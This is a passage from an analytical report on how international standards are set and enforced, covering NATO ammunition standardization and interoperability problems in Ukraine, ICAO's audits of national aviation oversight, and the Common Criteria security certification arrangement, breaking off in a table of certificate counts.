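Ford and Gould (2019), in *Military identities, conventional capability and the politics of NATO standardisation*, examine the three dominant competitors, the United States, West Germany and Britain. Each wanted standardization on its own terms, and none would compromise on priorities such as range and lethality. The Germans hoped their system would cut the weight of a soldier's equipment by up to 20%. The Americans had a rifle they had already used in Vietnam.

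The winning round, the SS109, came from the Belgian arms maker Fabrique Nationale. A British minister told Parliament that the allies' armaments directors had chosen 5.56 mm as the second calibre, with the SS109 as the basis for standardization, and had kept 7.62 mm as a standard too (Hansard, 1981).

American practice had largely decided the calibre before the trials began, since four of the six competing countries entered 5.56 mm rounds. The consensus process made an important change to the bullet. NATO requires the 5.56 mm round to pierce a 3.5 mm steel plate at 570 metres, while the 7.62 mm round, with nearly twice the muzzle energy, has to pierce the same plate at 550 metres. The United States accepted the result, and the earliest entry on Arvidsson's list of qualified 5.56 mm designs is an American design from 1987. Belgium's success also shows that a state's capability in standard-setting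 can differ from its military size. Finding a good bullet is a best-shot problem, so one excellent manufacturer was enough, and this one had the advantage of working in the calibre that the leading state already used.

The allies failed to agree on a rifle, partly because some candidates were still prototypes. As of 2009, NATO had no standard magazine or bayonet either, although people often refer to a "NATO magazine" or a "NATO bayonet."

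### The American move to 6.8 mm

The United States has since changed cartridge again. In April 2022 the US Army chose SIG Sauer to build a rifle and a light machine gun for a new 6.8×51 mm round, designed to defeat modern body armour at longer range. Wavell Room's *NATO and the Next Generation Squad Weapon*, an essay by a SIG Sauer employee who previously tested soldiers' equipment for the British defence ministry, argues that the Army has changed a basic part of NATO interoperability. The US Department of Defense owns the bullet, but SIG Sauer owns the brass-and-steel case that lets the cartridge withstand higher pressure. An ally would presumably need consent from both to make the whole cartridge at home.

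So far the change is small. *Next generation squad weapon continues fielding, seeing upgrades* (Army Times, 2025) reports that the Army had issued a little over 2,000 M7 rifles and 900 machine guns by October 2025. In *Army says M7 'production line has changed to the XM8' carbine*, Schogol (2026) reported that by June 2026 the production line had switched to the XM8, a lighter carbine in the same calibre, and that the Army had bought no M7s since October 2025. The Army is giving the weapons only to troops likely to fight at close quarters, and the Marine Corps has decided to keep its existing rifle. Ammunition comes partly from an interim line at an Army plant in Missouri. Emanski and Goetz (2026), in *Delivering tomorrow's small caliber ammunition lethality today*, expect equipment installation to begin in 2028 at a purpose-built factory there.

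Small Wars Journal (2025) found no other NATO country using the cartridge. France, Germany and the Netherlands had recently bought new 5.56 mm rifles, and some European allies were going back to 7.62 mm. Britain must replace its main service rifle. In a parliamentary answer in January, a minister promised to consider interoperability, including calibre (Ministry of Defence, *Firearms*, 2026). The calibre was still undecided in May, according to another parliamentary answer (Ministry of Defence, *Ammunition*, 2026).

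In *Grayburn*, a study of Britain's replacement rifle, Thomson and Watling (2026) advise against trying to match allies' choices at all. They argue that those choices already diverge and that Britain harmed itself by giving up the EM-2. They also point out that even with a shared calibre, some countries cannot use others' ammunition because they disagree about which bullet designs are lawful, and rifles tuned to one country's cartridges may work less reliably with foreign ones.

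Their advice is easier to follow now than it would have been in 1951. Churchill had to choose between two new cartridges, and the British one would have left his army without a major ally to share ammunition with. An ally that keeps 5.56 mm today can still share ammunition with most other members, the US Marines and the many American soldiers who are not due to receive the new weapons. Waiting therefore has few disadvantages, at least until the American change goes much further.

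### Fourteen reservations about one shell

For 155 mm artillery, five large members went beyond the NATO standard. In 2009 the United States, France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom signed a memorandum on ballistics meant to make their guns and ammunition as interchangeable as possible. It also influenced firms in countries that had not signed. Janes' *EXPAL expands 155 mm ammunition family*, for example, describes shells from a Spanish manufacturer that meet the memorandum's terms.

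Even so, by 2023, 14 of NATO's 31 members had reserved the right to deviate from the NATO standard, according to Admiral Rob Bauer, then head of NATO's military committee, in an interview with Siebold of Reuters that year. Bauer took this to mean that there were 14 different types of 155 mm ammunition, but a state may reserve the right and never use it, or two states may deviate in the same way. The number of models is certainly higher than 14, since Ukrainian forces alone have used nearly fifty kinds of high-explosive shell. Reuters repeated the figure of 14 in October 2024, in a report carried by the Deccan Herald, without naming the states or the parts of the standard their reservations covered.

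Bauer blamed the arms makers' business model, which he compared to making money from ink instead of printers. A howitzer can fire thousands of shells over decades of service, and if it accepts only its maker's ammunition, the government has to buy them all from that maker. In Bauer's account, there was enough business for everyone during the Cold War, but governments protected their own factories when defence budgets shrank. He also noted that the price of a shell had risen from €2,000 to €8,000 since the Russian invasion, though demand had soared in the same period, so the increase does not measure the cost of incompatible designs.

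A manufacturer can keep out competitors even when their shells fit the gun. Osman Tasman, a former NATO adviser on land armaments, explains in European Security & Defence that guarantee and maintenance contracts often allow only certain types and brands of ammunition. The manufacturer may also own the technical data that a competitor or another army would need. Artillery ammunition is a coordination problem for soldiers, but a government with a factory to protect gains something by departing from the standard. It may therefore decline to comply even when it can.

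Some departures are better justified. Tasman accepts that standards should leave room for new technology, and NATO cancelled its old standards for tank guns more than a decade ago, partly because some members thought they obstructed innovation. The same tension is now appearing in artillery. Shephard's *KNDS points RCH 155 towards longer-range artillery future* describes a Franco-German manufacturer's new gun. To increase range, its barrel exceeds the current NATO standard, at 58 times its bore diameter, or about nine metres.

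### Why compliant parts failed together

The standards' drafters had imagined one army borrowing another's ammunition in an emergency. Ukraine's army instead runs seventeen types of 155 mm howitzer, with components from many countries mixed in its supply chain. Soon after the first deliveries, its gunners were sending photographs of shells, fuzes and charges to NATO headquarters to ask whether they could fire them together. Euromaidan Press (2024), citing Reuters, quotes a NATO official who called the alliance's standardization "good on paper but not so good in the field".

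A shell that fits a gun may still be unsafe or inaccurate when fired from it. GPS Daily's *NATO in push for common military equipment standards* cites a Ukrainian diplomat's account of a Dutch shell that did not fit a German gun, a problem since resolved. Most of the documented problems, however, involved parts that fitted but did not work together.

The clearest example is the handheld setter that crews use to program some modern fuzes by induction. A NATO standard specifies the identification codes, message formats, signal sensitivity and power levels. Eric Johnson, a US artillery officer who advised on support for Ukraine, reports for the Modern War Institute that American setters failed to program another ally's fuzes although both devices complied with the standard. The setters' software did not include that type of fuze. The standard defined how the devices should communicate, but somebody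 still had to add each new fuze to each maker's software.

Propellant charges caused more dangerous failures. The American M107 shell, approved in 1958, cannot withstand some newer propellants. A modern American charge comes in canisters of five increments, but a crew can safely fire an M107 with no more than four increments. Each component meets the standard on its own, but unsafe combinations have damaged guns and killed crew members in Ukraine. Ukrainian forces have drawn up their own table of which parts they can use together.

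To fire accurately, gunners also need firing tables, which tell them how to set the gun for a given distance and ammunition. Artillery experts told Reuters that a crew without the right data for a shell could miss by 50 or 60 metres. The crew can correct its aim after watching the first rounds land, but that uses shells and gives the enemy time to move. Ukrainian software called Kropyva builds a rough table from two or three test shots at maximum range. The table is valid only for the conditions of those shots, such as the wind and barrel wear, but it is much better than having no table.

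Testing every combination in advance is not possible. NATO staff found more than 60,000 theoretical combinations among only five of the main producing countries. As a simplified example, suppose each of five countries has 2 guns, 4 shells, 3 fuzes and 4 charges, ignoring primers. Together they have 10 guns, 20 shells, 15 fuzes and 20 charges, which can be combined in 10 × 20 × 15 × 20 = 60,000 ways. If each country tests only its own equipment, it covers 2 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 96 combinations, so the five together cover 480, or 0.8% of the total. A sixth country with the same number of each item would add 96 tests and raise the total number of combinations to more than 124,000.

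Experts can rule out many combinations without testing them, since nobody would put an expensive long-range shell in an obsolete gun. At ten tests a day, the 60,000 would still take more than sixteen years. Testing each part once against an agreed set of reference parts would take only 65 tests, but it would catch a problem like the M107's only if the standard also limited the force that any charge may exert on a shell.

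### Central qualification and national retesting

For small arms, NATO tests ammunition in an agreed set of reference rifles, which it nominates. A newly nominated rifle must work with every 5.56 mm cartridge design that NATO has already qualified. In 2009 there were five nominated rifles and 17 qualified designs, or 85 pairings.

Two regional test centres, in the United Kingdom and the United States, handle ammunition up to 40 mm. A country sends in its cartridge, and the centre tests it according to a common manual. NATO-certified national laboratories can also run these tests. A design that passes receives a NATO number and a symbol for its crates, and the allies' armaments group formally declares it interchangeable. The maker then submits a production sample every year, or whenever it resumes production, so that later cartridges continue to match the version that passed.

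This system gives smaller states a cheap way to show that their ammunition is good. Lithuania joined NATO in 2004 and had a domestically made cartridge on the qualified list by May 2005. States also sponsor foreign products. The Netherlands sponsored an Austrian cartridge, and Belgium and France sponsored an Israeli one.

Countries can skip NATO qualification for small-arms ammunition they don't intend to share, and Tasman mentions occasional non-compliance, so Euromaidan Press goes too far in describing NATO as enforcing its small-arms standards. But NATO's procurement agency restricts its joint purchases of standard small-arms ammunition to qualified designs, so a manufacturer that wants those orders has a commercial reason to pass the tests.

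Artillery has no equivalent, because firing large shells is expensive, open-air results are hard to reproduce, and choosing a reference gun is difficult. Countries run their own tests and report which combinations of shell, fuze, charge and primer they have fired successfully from which guns. NATO compiles the reports in a publication, AOP-29. Each country decides how much weight to give an entry, which is not a certificate. Many countries retest listed combinations because their own regulations require it or because they have no agreement to recognize one another's results.

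By the time Ukrainian gunners needed AOP-29, it was also badly out of date. It had no data on systems fielded after the mid-1990s, or on the older equipment of countries that joined NATO later. The firing tables had been neglected too. In October 2024, a NATO official told Reuters that the alliance was close to completing them for the first time since the Cold War. The experts responsible for AOP-29 planned to release a digital edition by the end of 2025 that they could update continuously. They also maintain shared ballistics software that can sometimes estimate the result of an untested combination from tests of similar ones. Every ally can use such software, including those with no firing range of their own.

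### Small contingents and other people's stocks

NATO studied its battlegroups in Poland and the Baltic states soon after it deployed them, and the commanders named ammunition interchangeability among their top concerns. Some countries with small contingents don't set up their own supply lines or stores there and rely on those of the larger contributors. Olson and Zeckhauser's theory would predict this, and it isn't necessarily bad, since a separate supply line for every small contingent would be wasteful. But a small contingent can use a larger ally's shells only if they work in its guns and its government permits it to fire them.

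Permission to exchange ammunition may be harder to secure than technical compatibility. Nielsen, in *NATO Review article argues that now is the time to push*, summarizes a 2023 survey of three of the eight battlegroups, which found that the main obstacle was procedural rather than technical. National policies often require a long and costly qualification even for ammunition that meets the NATO standard. Some soldiers believed they could not exchange ammunition when they could. People at higher levels assumed, almost always wrongly, that restrictions would lapse in a war.

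The survey relied on what members of the battlegroups believed, so NATO Review's *Turning standard ammunition into sharable ammunition* presents its main observation as a perception among their leaders. That observation also seems to conflict with the technical failures in Ukraine. But a battlegroup includes a few armies that can prepare in peacetime, while Ukraine received whatever its supporters had in stock. National requalification is especially burdensome for a small army, which must spread the cost of a test over far fewer guns.

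### A recognition program and a generic round

The NATO Ammunition Recognition Program is meant to reduce this repeated testing. Tasman presents it as an answer to laws that require national certification, and as a possible route to common certification procedures or mutual recognition of certificates. If it works, a small ally could rely on tests that a larger one had already paid for. In the example with five countries, however, recognition would let all five use the 480 tested combinations but leave the other 59,520 untested. More testing capacity would help with those, and NATO is setting up a centre in Slovakia intended to cover large calibres.

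Another approach is to reduce the number of combinations. According to NATO (2026), Canada, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, Greece, Norway, Slovakia, Sweden and Türkiye agreed on 7 July 2026 to develop a prototype generic 155 mm round. The project is to set the parameters for a future munition that all allies could use interchangeably. If a single design fixed the shell, fuze, charge and primer, the five countries in the example would have to test it only in their ten guns. But existing stocks would remain, so for some years supply officers would have to manage the generic round as an additional type.

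None of the nine countries that launched the generic round in Ankara signed the 2009 memorandum. Lack of interest in common standards does not fully explain why the five signatories stayed out, since Britain, Germany and the United States were among roughly ten allies behind a letter of intent on artillery munitions in October 2024. France, Italy and Britain also joined a missile project at the Ankara event. The five may be content with the memorandum, or they may have more ammunition sales to protect. The nine can design a shell without them, but the five make many of the guns that would have to fire it. The American M777, the British AS-90, the French Caesar and the German PzH 2000 were all among the howitzers sent to Ukraine, and a manufacturer's guarantee on any of them could still exclude a generic round that fits.

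## Civil aviation rules and audits

Civil aviation has outside inspectors, whereas NATO's members mostly report on their own implementation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets standards for pilots, aircraft, airports and air traffic control. Since 1999 it has also audited whether governments can enforce them, which is one reason some proposals for AI governance use it as a model. Its audits show that many states have good aviation laws but too few inspectors to apply them.

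### How a standard takes effect

ICAO's standards form annexes to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created the organization. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* (2013) defines a Standard as a specification that states recognize as necessary for safe or regular international flight and undertake to conform to. States recognize a Recommended Practice as desirable and undertake only to try to conform to it.

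Member states normally comment on a draft before the ICAO Council votes on it. Only 36 states sit on the Council, and two-thirds of them, or 24, must vote in favor for the draft to be adopted. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Council Decision (EU) 2023/746* (2025) lists six EU countries that held seats in the previous two years and had to vote according to a common EU position. The other members can still object after the vote, but the text takes effect unless a majority of all members, at least 97 states, register disapproval.

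The ICAO Council adopted an amendment to the annex on airports on 7 March 2022 (ICAO, 2025). States had until 18 July to disapprove it and until 3 October to tell ICAO where their own rules would differ. The amendment applied from 3 November, so governments had about eight months to translate the text, compare it with national law, consult their airports and change their regulations.

### Differences and silence

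Under Article 38 of the convention, a state that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard, or considers different rules necessary, must notify ICAO immediately. This notice is called a difference. It resembles a NATO reservation, except that a state that doesn't respond to ICAO remains bound, whereas an ally that doesn't respond to NATO has ratified nothing. ICAO (2020) described its standards as having "conditional binding force", meaning that they bind a state except where it has notified a difference. A state that voted against an amendment and lost must still file a difference separately, because the vote does not count as notification.

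Suppose a new standard requires fire engines to reach any part of a runway within three minutes, and at one state's airports they take five. If the state files a difference, foreign airlines can allow for the slower response. Otherwise, the state breaches a binding standard and the airlines have no warning. To warn them, states must also publish significant differences in the national handbook that pilots and airlines use.

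States classify each difference as stricter than the standard, different in character, or less protective. According to wording reproduced by EU Monitor, EU members were to file a difference on aircraft emissions as "more exacting" because Europe's emissions trading covers a larger share of emissions on certain routes than ICAO's offsetting scheme does. ICAO's *Report on USOAP CMA Results* (2016) found that 27% of states had stricter rules than one personnel licensing provision required, while 40% had less protective rules than one airworthiness provision required.

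By 2024, according to ICAO's presentation on the airport amendment, 188 states had used its electronic system to notify differences. But many of the filings have large gaps. ICAO's *Report on Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach Results*, which covers 2019 to 2021, breaks down what states had reported about all the provisions:

| What states reported | Share of provisions |
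|---|---|
| No difference | 53.84% |
| Not applicable | 10.02% |
| Less protective | 3.74% |
| Different in character | 1.13% |
| More exacting | 1.12% |
| Too little information | 3.75% |
| Nothing | 26.40% |

States declared a difference for about 6% of provisions and left more than four times as many blank. Among provisions that applied and had complete entries, they declared a difference in one case out of ten. Actual differences may well be more common among the provisions left blank, since a state that lacks the staff to compare its rules with ICAO's probably also lacks the staff to update them.

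Coverage rose from 49% of provisions in 2005–2010 to 63.5% in 2013–2015 and about 70% in 2019–2021. The recent trend is less clear. ICAO wrote that coverage had fallen from 71% in 2016–2018, but its own chart shows about 65% for that period, which would make the change an increase.

A 2013 ICAO study found that most states that failed in this duty had no effective procedure for identifying differences. Frequent amendments, ambiguous wording and the need for translation made the work harder. ICAO had also weakened the incentive to file by publishing differences slowly. In some instances it took an average of 22 months after an amendment applied, so even a promptly filed difference could be out of date by the time it was published.

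States have since improved their procedures. According to an ICAO manual quoted by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, more than 70% of states had no effective system for identifying and notifying differences. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, found that over 60% of audited states had one by the end of 2024, but 80% still had difficulty identifying significant differences and publishing them in the national handbook.

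Well-staffed governments miss deadlines too. The European Commission counted ten cases between 2023 and 2025 in which EU law differed from newly adopted ICAO provisions. In late 2024, the EU approved its position on one set of differences three weeks after the ICAO amendments began to apply, because its rule-making was behind schedule.

### How ICAO scores a state

ICAO audits a government's ability to supervise aviation, not airlines. Auditors work through a list of protocol questions, such as whether the aviation authority has a training plan for its inspectors and follows it. The list used from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions. Each question belongs to one of eight subject areas, such as airworthiness or accident investigation, and to one of eight critical elements. The critical elements are the components of a working oversight system, from basic aviation law to the resolution of safety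 problems.

The auditors mark each question satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable. The effective implementation score is the number of satisfactory answers divided by the number of applicable questions. Suppose 90 of the 790 questions do not apply to a state because, for example, it builds no aircraft. If it has satisfactory answers to 474 of the other 700, it scores 67.7%. If it then writes 14 missing procedures and ICAO accepts them, its score rises to 488 ÷ 700, or 69.7%.

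Every question has the same weight. Only 52 of the 790 questions concern resolving safety problems, so a state to which all the questions applied could fail all 52 and still score 93%. ICAO partly corrects for this with two additional scores, one for questions that bear heavily on operational safety and one for the elements that concern day-to-day enforcement.

The kind of visit a state receives can also affect its score. A full audit can uncover new failures, but a validation mission looks only at questions the state has already failed, so it will normally raise the score or leave it unchanged. During the pandemic ICAO carried out more validations than audits, which it acknowledged had helped to lift the average. Full audits then resumed. Gains and losses almost cancelled out across the 42 full and focused audits from 2022 to 2024, with 25 raising the state's score by an average of 11 points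 and 17 lowering it by an average of 17 points.

### Results for 2022 to 2024

ICAO (2025) reported in a paper for its Assembly that the global average was 67.71% at the end of 2024, slightly lower than the 68.18% that ICAO (2022) had reported for the end of 2021. Of the 187 states that ICAO had audited, 133 scored at least 60% and 86 scored at least 75%.

The foreword to the audit report for the same period gives the average as 68.67% and attributes it to the audits of those three years. Later in the report, ICAO uses the same figure for a ten-year comparison of 159 states. These appear to be the states with at least one audit or validation since ICAO moved to continuous monitoring in 2013, while 67.71% appears to cover all 187. ICAO does not explain the discrepancy. If both averages are right, the other 28 states average about 62%, which is plausible for states that ICAO has not visited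 for a long time. The choice of figure matters because comparing 68.67% with the 68.18% for 2021 would make a small decline look like a small improvement.

The results by critical element reveal more than the average does.

| Critical element | Questions | 2014 | 2024 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 30 | 73.9% | 78.3% | +4.4 |
| Detailed regulations | 109 | 65.8% | 74.9% | +9.1 |
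| Organization and resources of the authority | 72 | 60.8% | 72.6% | +11.8 |
| Qualified technical staff | 51 | 48.5% | 63.2% | +14.7 |
| Technical guidance and tools | 130 | 63.8% | 71.7% | +7.9 |
| Licensing and certification | 233 | 69.4% | 74.0% | +4.6 |
| Surveillance | 113 | 58.6% | 63.1% | +4.5 |
| Resolving safety issues | 52 | 55.1% | 57.1% | +2.0 |

The three lowest scores in 2024 were 57.14% for resolving safety issues, 63.07% for surveillance and 63.21% for qualified staff. Over the decade, scores for law and regulations rose by about 7 points on average, while those for surveillance and resolving safety issues rose by about 3. The gap between the two averages grew from 13 points to 16.5. States have improved their rules faster than their enforcement, although the comparison is not exact because ICAO revised its questions during the decade.

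States score almost as well on the practical work of licensing and certification as on regulations. They are weaker at overseeing airlines after certifying them. Close to 30% of states lacked full procedures for checking that an airline met all the rules before certifying it, but 45% had not fully set up a programme for checking airlines afterwards. About 40% had no working procedure for escalating penalties, such as fines or suspensions, when an airline failed to correct a fault.

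ICAO has seen improvement in states that adopted or adapted regulations from elsewhere. Using another government's drafting in this way takes little effort and does no harm. But 35% of those states have no full process for updating the copied rules when ICAO changes its annexes, and a state can't copy inspections the way it copies regulations.

Staffing improved most but started from the lowest level. Part of the gain may be in paperwork, since this element includes qualification requirements and training records. In 45% of states, the authorities responsible for aviation safety or accident investigation still had no way to ensure they could recruit and keep enough qualified people, partly because airlines and other employers pay more. ICAO calls the lack of personnel the main obstacle to effective oversight.

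The contrast between rules and enforcement is greatest in Africa. These are ICAO's regional averages for 2024:

| Region | Regulations | Surveillance | Resolving safety issues | Regulations minus resolving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 77.2% | 76.8% | 70.5% | 6.8 |
| North and Central America and Caribbean | 68.5% | 58.1% | 56.6% | 11.9 |
| Asia and Pacific | 70.1% | 62.5% | 57.1% | 13.0 |
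| South America | 81.3% | 62.1% | 63.9% | 17.4 |
| Middle East | 86.2% | 68.0% | 60.9% | 25.3 |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 72.2% | 46.4% | 37.6% | 34.6 |
| Western and Central Africa | 77.8% | 48.5% | 35.7% | 42.1 |

Western and Central African states score slightly higher than European ones on regulations but about half as high on resolving safety issues. Since 2014 they have gained 22 points on regulations and 7 on resolving safety issues. Eastern and Southern Africa made more balanced progress, gaining 19 and 14 points. A lack of money cannot fully explain the gap between the two scores, because the Middle East scores highest of any region on regulations and still has a gap of 25 points.

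Some authorities may also be learning to pass the audit without improving their inspections. In air navigation, ICAO found that states often wrote their guidance for inspectors to mirror ICAO's own audit protocol questions, and that the guidance was usually unclear about what an inspector should check or how.

It is also hard to show how much the audits have reduced accidents. ICAO compares the actual number of fatal accidents with a projection that applies the lowest accident rate from 1975–1999 to later traffic. Accidents have fallen well below the projection, but it assumes that the rate would never have dropped below its pre-audit low. Better technology alone would probably have lowered the rate further, and ICAO itself attributes the improvement to several causes.

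### Postponed audits, urgent concerns and borrowed staff

ICAO carried out 36 full audits in the three years. At that rate it would need about 16 years to audit every member once, although it also uses focused audits and validations. States postponed ten safety activities in those years. Because ICAO chooses states partly by risk, a postponement can delay a visit where it is most needed. States were much more reluctant about ICAO's separate security audits, and asked to postpone about 30% of them.

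A government that postpones an audit keeps its old score for longer. ICAO now reports postponements, and the reasons for them, to its members. If a state withdraws less than 120 days before a visit, ICAO asks it to repay any costs that ICAO cannot recover. ICAO can also escalate to a formal demand for information. By the end of 2024, it had never audited six members: Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen. The global average excludes them, and several would probably score low.

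When auditors find a deficiency that puts safety at immediate risk, ICAO declares a significant safety concern. It identified eleven from 2022 to 2024, and states resolved five. Nine remained at the end of the period, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. Russia has a large aviation industry, so a shortage of engineers is an unlikely explanation there. The auditors found one more in 2025, according to ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025*.

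The audit programme depends on a few governments for long-term staff. Eight of ICAO's 193 member states lent it staff for long periods between 2022 and 2024: Canada, China, the Dominican Republic, France, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency did too. Most of the eight are large or wealthy, as Olson and Zeckhauser would have predicted, but the Dominican Republic is neither. At least 23 other states, including Chad, Mauritania and Togo, lent staff for short periods. The inspectors on loan benefit by seeing how other authorities work and how auditors judge them.

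This dependence makes the programme fragile. ICAO's *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process* found that the programme relied heavily on seconded staff and consultants, that some of its funding was not guaranteed, and that three of the eight audit areas had no dedicated standards officer. If a few governments recalled their experts, ICAO would struggle to maintain even its present pace.

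### Pressure from the American and European markets

The Chicago Convention obliges governments to recognize a foreign airworthiness certificate or pilot's licence only if the issuing state's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. Governments can therefore ground a foreign airline if those requirements fall short, but a low ICAO score does not ground it automatically. A government with a large market can use this power to make an ICAO standard a condition of entry to that market.

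The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed foreign aviation authorities since 1992. It rates countries, not airlines, so a well-run airline can face restrictions because of its government's failings. Airlines from a Category 1 country can apply to open or expand services to the United States. If the country falls to Category 2, they can keep their existing flights under closer inspection but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those flights under their own codes. The European Union has had a common list of banned airlines since 2006, and can ban a single airline or every airline that a state certifies.

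Both systems use ICAO's standards, and the European Commission counts the regulation behind the EU list among the European safety rules that reflect ICAO's annexes. But the United States and the EU can act without ICAO's permission. Because they control access to their own airports, they have something like Gruber's go-it-alone power, although here they use it to enforce a standard that the other states have already accepted.

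States have taken very different lengths of time to recover from downgrades and bans. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and restored its rating in September 2023. Thailand lost its Category 1 rating in December 2015 and regained it only in April 2025. The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, began readmitting them in 2009 and lifted the last bans in 2018. In each case oversight had to improve before the restrictions ended, so the penalties probably led states to focus on it.

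These recoveries do not show how much the penalties contributed. Regulators act when a country's oversight is unusually poor, and some improvement would often follow without a penalty. The penalties also tend to coincide with other pressure. ICAO declared a significant safety concern in Thailand months before the American downgrade, and it regularly exchanges information about its monitoring with the United States and the EU. A fair test would compare penalized states with similar states that had equally poor oversight but few flights to America or Europe. ICAO's regional averages do not separate these two groups, so they cannot be used for this comparison.

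Market pressure also affects some states much more than others. Mexican airlines depend heavily on American routes, so a downgrade hurts them and gives them a reason to lobby for a better aviation authority. An airline that flies only within its own country loses little from a European ban, and its government may feel no pressure.

Critics object that such penalties punish states for being poor. ICAO's findings give this some support, since the main obstacle is a lack of qualified people and 35% of states have no effective way of ensuring that their safety authorities have enough money. A ban does not train inspectors and may reduce the revenue that pays for them, and ICAO warned that the recent fall in airline operations could worsen some authorities' funding problems. However, passengers face the same danger whether an authority is unable or unwilling to do its job, and a ministry that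 has ignored its aviation authority for years may finally fund it when the national airline loses a route. The objection is therefore stronger against penalties that come without help than against restrictions in general.

### Help for weaker authorities

ICAO gives advice through its audits and also runs courses. From 2022 to 2024, it held 14 workshops with 490 participants from 150 states. Its online course for government employees reached 1,672 people from 116 states between 2011 and the end of 2024, or about 14 people per state over 13 years. Both the workshops and the course mainly explain how the audits work. They can help a capable authority present its evidence, but a country with no airworthiness inspectors needs money for salaries and long technical training.

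Small states can share an aviation authority instead of each running their own. The Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority supervises aviation for several island states that would each struggle to employ a full set of specialists. But a failure at a shared authority can affect several states at once, as in 2021, when a single significant safety concern about this one affected five. ICAO sent validation missions in 2022 and 2023, and by the end of 2024 none of the five was on the list of states with unresolved concerns.

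States can likewise delegate accident investigations to a regional body or another government. They remain legally responsible and must keep their own investigation authority, which ICAO suggests could be as small as one to three people. This is far more realistic for a small country than a complete team of investigators, but those few people must still be able to open an investigation, deal with the organization conducting it and understand its findings.

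## Common Criteria security certificates

The Common Criteria, which ISO also publishes as ISO/IEC 15408, are a set of rules for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls, office printers and the chips in passports. A ministry that wants a secure firewall can ask for a Common Criteria certificate instead of testing the firewall itself. The main international arrangement in computer security, the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), allows it to accept a certificate from another member country. ICAO expects every government to have working aviation inspectors, even if it shares them with its neighbours, but a government can join the CCRA without a laboratory or any testing staff, because some members only accept certificates that others issue.

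### How an evaluation works

A manufacturer that wants to sell a firewall to government ministries first writes a security target, which lists its security claims for that product. It can choose the claims itself or take them from a protection profile, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) defines as the security requirements for a category of products, regardless of how each product works internally. Profiles make certificates easier to compare, because without one, a firewall with three modest claims and a firewall with twenty demanding claims can both pass.

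The manufacturer then hires a laboratory, usually a commercial company, that a certification body has licensed. The laboratory studies the design documents, tests the firewall and looks for weaknesses an attacker could exploit, following a companion manual called the Common Evaluation Methodology. It sends its findings to the certification body, which is part of a government or works under government supervision. The certification body monitors the evaluation, reviews the findings and issues the certificate. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products*, a certification report and the security target must accompany every certificate, so a buyer can find out which features the laboratory examined.

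Seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, indicate how much evidence the laboratory examined. At EAL1 it mostly checks that the product does what its documentation describes. At EAL4 it also looks at source code, and at EAL7 the developer must supply a formal mathematical treatment of the design. A plus sign, as in EAL4+, means the evaluation included some requirements from above the stated level. A higher level takes longer and costs more. It means that a third party has seen more evidence for the manufacturer's claims, but, as the consultancy Corsec points out in *NIAP's Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles*, it doesn't mean that the product is more secure.

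### Members that issue and members that accept

The founding text, *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates* (2000), was meant to let governments buy a certified product without evaluating it again. It created two classes of member. A certificate-authorizing member sponsors a certification body in its own country and approves its certificates. A certificate-consuming member accepts those certificates and may have no means of evaluating products itself. Both classes have seats on the management committee.

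The CCRA membership list of late 2025 has 18 authorizing and 13 consuming members. It omits Cyprus, which joined as a consuming member in July 2025, according to the country's Digital Security Authority. Including Cyprus, the CCRA had 32 members.

The consumers include Ethiopia, Indonesia and Pakistan, but also Austria, Denmark, Israel and the United Kingdom. The United Kingdom was a founder and issued certificates for years. It now only accepts them, almost certainly not because it lacks computer-security experts. Finland and Greece also took part from the start and are consumers today. A member's class is therefore a poor guide to its capability, and many states show no sign of wanting to become issuers.

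Recognition is not legally binding, unlike OECD members' promise to accept one another's chemical safety data. Participants agree not to enforce the arrangement in any court, and each pays its own costs of taking part. A participant can refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with the law, or if the product will be used to protect classified information. If talks fail to settle a dispute, a participant can stop recognizing the certificates in question and notify the committee.

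An authorizing member that refused certificates without cause would risk having others refuse its own. A consuming member issues no certificates, but if it refused those of others, it would have to test the products itself or do without them, so it also has a strong reason to keep accepting certificates.

### From consumer to issuer

Under the current text, which dates from 2014, a state must spend two years as a consumer before it can start issuing recognized certificates. It must then pass a shadow certification, in which experts from other members watch how its certification body works. The management committee's procedure, *Conducting Shadow Certifications* (2020), sets out the steps:

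1. **Application.** The state agrees to pay all the visiting team's costs, whether or not it passes, and offers at least two product evaluations for review. These must be finished or well advanced.
2. **Preparation.** At least two experts, each with two or more years' experience as a certifier, begin reading the certification body's rules about four weeks before the visit. They look at how it trains staff, handles conflicts of interest and keeps its laboratories consistent. The applicant has to supply its documents in English.
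3. **Visit.** The team spends up to two weeks at the certification body, interviewing certifiers and following at least one evaluation through the files. It does not redo the laboratory's work. It checks whether the certification body had good enough evidence, and enough skill, to tell whether the laboratory had done the work properly.
4. **Decision.** The applicant has six months to correct any faults. The members then vote, and acceptance requires unanimous consent.

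Other members reassess each certification body at least every five years.

The visit is probably the cheapest part of the process. Before it can apply, a state needs trained certifiers, a licensed laboratory and manufacturers willing to go through an evaluation in a country whose certificates other states do not yet recognize. The procedure eases this last difficulty a little, because the team can review two further evaluations from the previous twelve months if it has time. If those evaluations meet the requirements, the products also receive recognized certificates.

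### Which countries issue the certificates

Certification bodies issued 382 certificates in 2024, according to *CC Statistics 2024* by the Spanish testing company jtsec. A table in the Common Criteria portal's *Certified Products List* covers all certificates valid in mid-2025.

| Country | Issued in 2024 | Valid in mid-2025 | Valid at EAL5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 74 | 407 | 282 |
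| United States | 73 | 186 | 0 |
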